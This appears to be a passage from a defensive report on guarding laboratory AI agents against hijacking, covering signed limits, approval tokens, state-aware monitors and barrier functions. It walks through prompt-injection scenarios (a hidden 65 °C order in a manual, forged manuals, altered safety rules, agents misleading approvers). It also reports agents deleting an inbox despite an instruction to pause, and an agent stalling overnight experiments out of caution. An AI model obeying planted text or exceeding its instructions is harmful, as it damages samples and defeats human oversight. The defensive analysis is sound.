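LAP's signatures also help against command C, which raises the shaker's stored limit. The laboratory signs a description of each instrument, including its limits and safety classes. If the agent changes the limit from 80 to 110 °C, the signature no longer matches the description. The signature protects the limit as long as the agent can't use the laboratory's signing key and the shaker's software enforces the limits in the signed description.

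### What LAP's designers say it can't prevent

The designers list careless approval first. They require the request to show the settings in readable form, along with the side effects and the hazard class, because nobody can judge a request from a hash alone. They also recommend limits on how quickly a person can approve requests, and a second signature for S3 operations. A second signature helps only if the second person checks the request instead of trusting the first person.

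An attacker who has taken over an instrument's own software can make it misreport its state or ignore the tokens. LAP therefore treats the software's report on its interlocks as advisory and relies on physical interlocks as the last line of defence.

Instrument descriptions can also understate a hazard. A laboratory might put a dangerous function in S1 by mistake, or to avoid frequent approval requests, and its signature on the description would still be valid. The designers point out that an attacker could exploit this more easily than they could take over an instrument's software. For example, an attacker might use a forged manual to persuade the instrument's owner to put a function in too low a class. From then on, every agent could use that function without approval.

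LAP's remedy is a minimum safety class for each kind of function, which the research community would agree on and instrument registries could check. The check needs a shared vocabulary for kinds of instruments, and LAP's designers say work on it has not begun. For now, a laboratory has to ask someone who knows the instrument to review the instrument's safety classes before signing.

A hijacked agent can do anything that a person has already allowed. A single-use token allows one specific task. A standing permission can allow much more, so the laboratory has to define it carefully. For example, permission for "heating on shaker 1" allows command B, but permission for "heating to between 36 and 38 °C on shaker 1" does not.

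### Approvals that nobody is there to give

Agents are attractive partly because they can work at night, when approval is hardest to get. QuEra let Claude run its laser experiments overnight. According to noze, Claude often stopped to wait for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused all night. noze quotes the team as preferring an overly cautious agent to one that is not cautious enough. QuEra's post doesn't mention the pauses. It describes people "reviewing every step" but also unattended overnight runs, so they must have done at least some of the reviewing afterwards, when a review can catch a bad result but can't prevent damage to a sample.

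In noze's account, Claude itself decided which actions were risky enough to need confirmation. This may prevent some honest mistakes, but it is weak protection against hijacking because planted text may change the model's judgement of what is risky. A direct order to ask first is also just text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, wrote that her agents had deleted her entire inbox after she told them to pause for confirmation. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), a Fortune article, adds that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Nothing in Yue's account suggests an attack. A separate program that refused to delete anything without a token would have stopped the agents despite their ignoring the instruction.

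Requiring approval for everything wouldn't have suited QuEra either. In one series of tests, noze reports, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours, or about one every two and a half minutes. If each had needed approval, someone would have had to stay up all night answering requests, and by the hundredth they would probably have stopped comparing the numbers with the plan.

Security researchers call this approval fatigue. The LAP design treats it as a danger, and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns about people who approve by reflex, but neither measures how quickly it sets in. Liu's tests of execution controls included the extreme case of an operator who approved every request, and more than half of the violations succeeded. A real person would presumably catch some of them, but how many depends on how often the system requests approval and how often the answer is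 yes. A laboratory could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly wrong request and counting how many people reject it.

Two other early users of the Model Hardware Standard made different choices about when to ask. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a qPCR reaction, which copies a piece of DNA through repeated heating and cooling. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* says that the agent recognizes the pattern in the measurements and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, the agent ends the reaction and cools the instrument to 4 °C. Anthropic's announcement says only that the agent "halts the procedure at the right moment", which could mean that the agent decides alone. Neither account explains what happens if nobody answers. The laboratory has to settle this beforehand, because the reaction keeps running if neither the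 researcher nor the agent acts.

The Carnegie Mellon agent, by contrast, could discard its plate and change the concentration without asking. The highest concentrations had saturated the signal, so the fitted curve fell short of the agent's quality threshold, an R² of 0.9 (where 1 is a perfect fit). The plate held a dye in place of a real drug candidate, so there was little reason to wait until morning for approval before discarding it.

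It would be reckless to give an agent the same freedom with a patient's only tissue sample. The command to discard a plate is identical in both cases, so the laboratory has to set the rule for each experiment rather than assign the command a fixed safety class. A hijacker could also cause harm without making the agent exceed its permissions, by planting text that makes good results look poor until the agent has thrown away every plate. A cap on the number of plates or on spending would limit the loss.

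Sometimes the equipment requires a person anyway. When a camera at Tetsuwan Scientific, another early user, detected bubbles in a tube, the system sent an operator a Slack message to carry the sealed plate to a centrifuge and back, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* Someone handling the plate may notice that it is hot, cracked or the wrong one, although nobody designed this step as a safety check.

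### Asking only about departures

The LAP design recommends standing permissions with a defined scope for frequent S2 operations, so that people can reserve their attention for rare and hazardous ones. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* similarly suggests that a person approve a procedure and a budget in advance, and be asked again only when the agent proposes a significant departure from them.

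In the shaker case, a researcher could approve the whole run in the afternoon, before the agent starts reading, with limits taken from the original protocol: one plate, on this shaker, at 36 to 38 °C, for 30 minutes. A program would allow every command within those limits and hold any others for the researcher to review. If a planted instruction makes the agent ask for 65 °C, that may be the only request the researcher gets all night, and they are much more likely to read it than if it were number 212 of 363.

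The program also needs instructions for handling the plate while it waits. LAP puts a task on hold if it lacks the necessary approval, but heat-sensitive protein may not survive eight hours at 37 °C. The researcher could specify that, if nobody answers within ten minutes, the shaker cools the plate to 4 °C and ends the run. The right temperature depends on the sample, so the researcher should set it when approving the run in the afternoon. An unanswered request should never count as consent, since an attacker could then get a command approved by making the agent send the request at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to answer.

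This arrangement suits experiments whose normal course is known in advance. It adds little protection against a temperature setting planted by an attacker when the approved range has to be wide, as in a search for the protein's unfolding temperature. In that case, the researcher could use a small part of the sample for the search and keep the rest off the machine.

### Can a hijacked agent mislead the approver?

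A hijacked agent can probably mislead the person approving its commands if that person relies on the agent's own explanation. For example, an agent that has read an order to incubate at 65 °C hidden in a manual may explain that it is following the manual, which is true in a sense. If the order is in white type, a researcher who opens the manual to check won't see it. The explanation can mislead even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

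Neither the EOS team nor the InstrMCP team tested this. However, the EOS trials show that an agent can leave out important points even when nobody is attacking it. Most errors arose because the agent made assumptions without asking the scientist, such as that a balance did not need to be zeroed before weighing. When the team gave the agent a tool for asking questions, it noticed that the crystallization request didn't say what to optimize. This helped, but a person who relies on the agent to point out problems will still miss the ones it doesn't mention.

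In LAP, the shaker's software sends the approval request to the agent, which relays it to the person and brings back the signed token. A hijacked agent could tell the person that the task is for 37 °C when the task awaiting approval is for 65 °C. If the approver's own software computes the hash from the settings on the screen, the token will be valid only for 37 °C, and the shaker will refuse to heat to 65 °C. If that software merely signs a hash supplied by the agent, the person will approve heating to 65 °C even though the screen shows 37 °C.

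A laboratory can avoid this by sending requests directly from the instrument's software to an approval screen that the agent can't change. If requests have to pass through the agent, the instrument's software can sign them so that the approver's software detects any alteration.

What the screen shows matters too. For command B, it could show "protocol: 37 °C; requested: 65 °C; source: shaker manual", with the agent's explanation below, labelled as such. The protocol value should come from a copy saved before the run, because a hijacked agent that supplies both numbers can make them agree. With the two temperatures side by side, the researcher can reject the request without knowing that anyone has tampered with the manual.

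## What can be done about commands that are dangerous only in a certain state or order?

Command D, which sends the robot arm for the plate while the shaker is still moving, passes every check on single commands. To refuse it, a guard (a program that can block commands) must check where the arm is and whether the shaker is moving at that moment, and it must have the laboratory's rule that the arm may not reach into a moving shaker. The guard also needs the history of the run, because taking the plate from a stopped shaker after five minutes breaks nothing but ruins a 30-minute incubation.

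*LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent with a gate of this kind. The gate allows an action only if it is well formed, fits the experiment's progress so far, and is physically feasible in the current state. For example, it blocks a command to pick up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube.

A rule about order alone would stop only the crudest form of command D. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a monitor for general agents that adds each proposed tool call to the record of earlier calls and checks whether the result still obeys the rules. Such a monitor could require a stop command before the arm moves. But if the agent stops the shaker and sends the arm one second later, the shaker is still turning even though the order is correct. The guard needs a speed reading to detect this.

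Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, keep such readings in a central record of the laboratory's state. Their software checks an experiment against this record before it starts and against live readings as it runs. They included the second check because calibration drifts, safety depends on current conditions, and many steps can't be reversed. They used the design to run a real conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan.

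### Where the agent may act alone

*Safe-SDL*, a framework published in February 2026, gives the most detailed theory of such guards. It focuses on the "syntax-to-safety gap", meaning that a model can write a protocol that is dangerous to carry out even though every command in it is valid.

The framework starts with an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which autonomy is allowed. The term comes from self-driving vehicles, which may be approved for some roads and weather but not others. *Safe-SDL* expresses the domain as a list of functions of the laboratory's state that must each stay at or below zero. To keep the shaker's temperature T from exceeding 80, the function is T − 80. For command D, a laboratory could multiply the shaker's speed by a number that is 1 when the gripper is within 20 cm of the shaker and 0 otherwise. The product is above zero only when the shaker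 is moving and the gripper is that close.

Choosing the right conditions requires knowledge of the equipment. In one *Safe-SDL* example, an arm takes samples from a vessel while a stirrer is running inside, so a general ban on approaching moving equipment would block legitimate work. The framework hands control to a person when an operation comes near the edge of the domain.

At least one later design, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), has adopted the idea. It turns limits such as clearances and maximum shaking speeds into conditions that a program checks in a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory, before an experiment runs.

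### How fast may the shaker approach its limit?

A control barrier function keeps equipment inside its permitted conditions while it operates. The function, h, measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the equipment is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The controller limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. In the common version that *Safe-SDL* gives, the condition is:

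dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a rate constant that the laboratory chooses. For a shaker with a limit of 80 °C, h = 80 − T, where T is its temperature in °C. At 70 °C the margin is 10 °C, so if γ is 0.1 per minute, the shaker may heat by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 °C per minute.

| Temperature | Margin h | Fastest permitted heating |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 40 °C | 4 °C per minute |
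| 70 °C | 10 °C | 1 °C per minute |
| 79 °C | 1 °C | 0.1 °C per minute |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | None |

A shaker that starts at 70 °C and always heats as fast as the condition allows reaches 76.3 °C after 10 minutes and 79.5 °C after 30, but it never reaches 80 °C. A larger γ allows faster heating. With γ at 0.5 per minute, the limit at 70 °C would be 5 °C per minute.

To apply the condition, the controller needs a model of the equipment, which *Safe-SDL* writes as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, f(x) is how the state changes without any command, and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. The controller then picks the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the agent's request, regardless of the agent's reasons. At 70 °C, for example, a request for 3 °C per minute is reduced to 1 °C per minute, while a request for 0.5 °C per minute is unchanged.

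The guarantee fails if no available command satisfies the condition. Suppose a sample at 70 °C heats itself by 2 °C per minute, and full cooling can offset only 0.5 °C per minute. The temperature will then rise by at least 1.5 °C per minute whatever the controller does. The laboratory would have to keep such samples out of the permitted domain or cool them sooner.

A barrier at 80 °C would only slow command B, which sets 65 °C. If the laboratory sets h = 38 − T for this run, the controller allows at most 0.1 °C per minute at 37 °C, and the plate never exceeds 38 °C. As with a declared limit, someone has to supply the right number for the experiment.

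For command D, h could be the gripper's distance from the moving shaker minus 20 cm, so that the arm slows down as it approaches and stays at least 20 cm away. But another program might start the shaker when the arm is already closer than that. h then drops from a safe value to a negative one at once, and the controller has no time to slow the arm.

### Lock, check, then move

*Safe-SDL* deals with such conflicts through transactions, an idea from databases, in which a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all. It calls its procedure CRUTD, after the phases create, read, undergo, test and do. Applied to command D, it would go as follows:

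1. **Create.** The agent requests that the arm fetch the plate, and the system logs the request.
2. **Read.** The system locks the arm and the shaker so that no other program can command them. It then reads the sensors, which show the shaker turning at 500 revolutions per minute.
3. **Undergo.** A digital twin simulates the whole movement, because a collision can happen on the way to a safe position.
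4. **Test.** A program compares the simulated states with the permitted domain. The gripper would enter while the shaker is turning, so the system cancels the request before anything moves.
5. **Do.** If the shaker had been still, the arm would now move. The system would stop it if the sensor readings departed too far from the simulation.
6. **Confirm.** The system would check that the plate had arrived and release the locks.

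Without the locks, the check might find at 10:00:00 that the shaker isn't moving, another agent might start it at 10:00:03, and the arm might arrive at 10:00:05. The locks have to cover every route to the device, including the button on its front panel. An agent that crashes or is hijacked could keep a device locked for hours. *LAP* limits this by making each reservation expire unless the agent renews it.

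When an operation fails halfway, a database can restore its earlier contents, but a laboratory can't undo a spill. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a similar procedure and notes that coordinating the software doesn't make a physical step reversible. Its scheduler would choose whether to retry the step, compensate for the failure or give up. If the arm stops with a plate in its gripper, compensating might mean putting the plate down in a reserved spot. A laboratory has to plan such recovery steps for each device.

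### What has Safe-SDL tested?

Barrier functions are an established method in control theory, and their guarantees follow mathematically if the equipment model and sensor readings are accurate enough. *Safe-SDL* reports no experiment of its own testing the complete framework in a laboratory. It cites LabSafety Bench, which found that language models overlook hazards. That finding is a good reason to put a guard outside the language model, but it doesn't show how well this guard would perform.

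*Safe-SDL* also presents a timeline of a prevented accident. The agent asks to add a catalyst all at once, the simulation predicts a dangerous jump in temperature, and the system rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a "documented intervention" but doesn't give the laboratory, the date or any measurements, so it is better read as a worked example.

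The main working system *Safe-SDL* cites is *UniLabOS* (2025), software for running automated laboratories. UniLabOS can simulate a sequence of commands to check for collisions before sending them, and when it updates a material's recorded location, it checks that the material has physically moved. Its developers demonstrated it in four real settings. But in UniLabOS, CRUTD stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations on laboratory materials and their records. The demonstrations therefore support some of *Safe-SDL*'s ideas but don't test its six-phase procedure. *Safe-SDL* leaves its own deployment results to a future version.

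### Turning written rules into monitors

A guard also needs the laboratory's rules in a form that a program can check, and most of them exist only as sentences in manuals and procedures. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a language model to translate such sentences into six fields. For the invented rule "Do not reach into the shaker until it has stopped", the translation might be:

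| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Order of steps |
| Objects | Robot arm, shaker |
| Actions covered | Pick, place |
| Condition | Shaker speed is zero |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

An ordinary program turns these fields into a runtime monitor, a check that runs before each covered action. The program rejects a translation that has missing fields, unknown substances or a condition it can't implement. During the experiment, the monitor compares the proposed action with the current state and passes, modifies or blocks it. This stage uses no language model, so a sentence planted in a log can't change the result.

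The translation is the weak point. The team collected 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, reference works and experts, and paraphrased them to make 812 examples. When tested on rules from a kind of source it had not seen in training, the model scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule covers, but it reproduced the exact condition in only 23.1 per cent of cases. Some of the other translations may have expressed the same condition differently, but a small error can reverse a rule. For example, if the model writes "shaker speed is above zero" as the condition for entry, the monitor lets the arm in only when the shaker is moving.

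Yang, Ji and colleagues then replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios through the monitors.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitors | 7 | 1 |
| Simple pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translations | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard missed 29 unsafe scenarios. It missed 16 of them even with perfect translations because it had no suitable type of monitor, such as one that tracks a reaction giving off heat. Translation errors caused the other 13 misses. Simple pattern matching caught only seven fewer scenarios than the trained model. It is unclear why seven scenarios counted as caught with no monitors.

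The paper's best-known result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent in a simulated laboratory. The 39.5 per cent comes from monitors that the same language model wrote before its special training, so the comparison shows how much translation improved, not how much having a guard helps.

A pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour gives better evidence about that benefit. With the full system, rule violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, and task completion rose from 10 to 40 per cent of runs. However, a filter that caps the arm's speed and keeps its joints away from their limits cut violations to 0.9 on its own. Much of the improvement therefore came from general limits on movement, which don't require translating any rules. The filter uses margins like those of a barrier function, but Yang, Ji and colleagues don't claim that it provides a barrier function's mathematical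 guarantee. They ran all of these tests in simulation.

### If someone tampers with the rules

Yang, Ji and colleagues don't discuss or test what happens if an attacker changes the text of a rule. The program that builds the monitors checks whether a translation has the right form, so a false rule in the right form would pass.

Suppose a forged manual allows the arm to enter when the shaker is turning at less than 300 revolutions per minute. If the laboratory also keeps the original rule, the arm will probably stay blocked, because that rule's monitor still detects a violation. An attacker would therefore gain more by altering the original rule. Changing the actions it covers from "pick, place" to "place" would let the arm collect a plate from a moving shaker. Changing its response from "block" to "log" would record the violation without stopping the arm.

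A false rule that is too strict can also do damage. If it forbids stopping the shaker before the 30 minutes are up, the monitor will block a necessary stop when a plate comes loose. Emergency stops should therefore bypass these monitors.

The laboratory can translate its rules into monitors before the agent starts reading, working from a copy of the rules that a named person maintains. That person can read the six fields and test each monitor on one situation it should block and one it should allow. As with stored limits, the agent's account should not be able to change the monitors. Translating and checking each rule takes some work, but the laboratory would have to repeat it only when that rule changes.

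### Spending limits and a sample's history

Some harm builds up over many individually acceptable steps, as when a hijacked agent keeps discarding good plates and starting again. *LAP* provides a budget cap for such cases. Each instrument function has a declared cost, and the instrument rejects any task that would push the current reservation's total above the cap. If a run costs $40 and the cap is $200, the agent can do five runs.

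The agent makes the reservation, and including a spending cap is optional. A hijacked agent could leave the cap out, set it very high, or release the instrument and reserve it again with a fresh budget. The cap helps against hijacking only if the Lab Coordinator, a program that oversees all the instruments, sets it and adds up spending across reservations. LAP makes the coordinator responsible for enforcing cumulative budgets. Money is also a poor measure of some losses, since heating a patient's only tissue sample may cost almost nothing.

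LAP also passes on a record of each sample's condition. If an instrument has information about a sample that matters for later steps, such as its sensitivity to air or that it has been hot, it attaches this to its signed result. The coordinator and the next instrument must compare the record with that instrument's limits before anyone loads the sample. This could prevent an agent from making an air-sensitive material and then measuring it in open air, which is dangerous even though each step is safe by itself.

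The same record could reveal command B after the fact. The shaker would report that the plate had reached 65 °C, and the coordinator could refuse to send the plate to the reader if it had a rule that this protein must stay below 40 °C. The samples would still be lost, but a false result would not enter the records. LAP doesn't supply the temperature rule, because the shaker doesn't hold data on which proteins tolerate heat and the reader's limits cover only its own operation.

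Both measures need a coordinator to work across several instruments, and LAP doesn't require one when an agent works with a single instrument. Like the rest of LAP, both are untested.

### When the reading is wrong or forged

All of these guards depend on accurate information about the laboratory's state. If the shaker's thermometer sticks at 70 °C, the barrier calculation always gives a margin of 10 °C and keeps allowing the plate to heat by 1 °C per minute. Unless the heater has an independent limit, a plate that starts at 70 °C could reach 80 °C after ten minutes and 90 °C after twenty. If the thermometer instead always reads 10 °C too low, the controller would let the true temperature approach 90 °C while the displayed temperature approached 80 °C.

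Command D has a similar problem if the driver reports the shaker's commanded speed instead of its actual speed. After a stop command, such a driver reports zero while the shaker is still turning. A guard that relies on the agent to report whether the shaker has stopped is worse, because a planted sentence might be enough to produce a false answer. The guard should get its readings directly from the equipment and block movement if a reading is missing or old.

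A safety margin can cover ordinary measurement error. If the thermometer may be wrong by 2 °C, the laboratory can use h = 78 − T, which reduces the permitted heating at a reading of 70 °C from 1 to 0.8 °C per minute. The margin does not protect against an attacker who can choose the reading.

*Safe-SDL* recommends requiring independent sensors to agree before a critical step. It describes an automated laboratory that checked a product by mass spectrometry, which could not distinguish the product from a by-product of the same mass. The system treated the synthesis as successful and went on to the next steps. The remedy was a second method of analysis that works on a different principle. The instrument's own records may not be enough either, since *AEGIS* (2026), on software for pipetting robots, warns that a robot's log will miss some physical failures.

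A camera or a vibration sensor on the bench could confirm that the shaker has stopped. Two speed readings from the same driver would not be independent, since anyone who controlled the driver could forge both. The same problem weakens *Safe-SDL*'s claim that its layers protect independently. If the simulation, the rule check and the barrier controller all use the same false speed reading, all three will approve the arm's movement.

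*Safe-SDL* also compares readings with what the simulation predicted, and treats a persistent difference as a sign of a faulty sensor or a poor model. This check would reveal a thermometer that sticks while the heater is on. It would be less useful against an attacker who can replace the readings with the predicted ones.

Physical safeguards can still work when the software has false information. Many laboratory centrifuges, for example, keep the lid locked until the rotor stops. A shaker could have a similar cover, released by a motor switch that no agent or driver can override. The switch can fail, so it needs regular testing, but an attacker can't change it by adding text to a manual or log.
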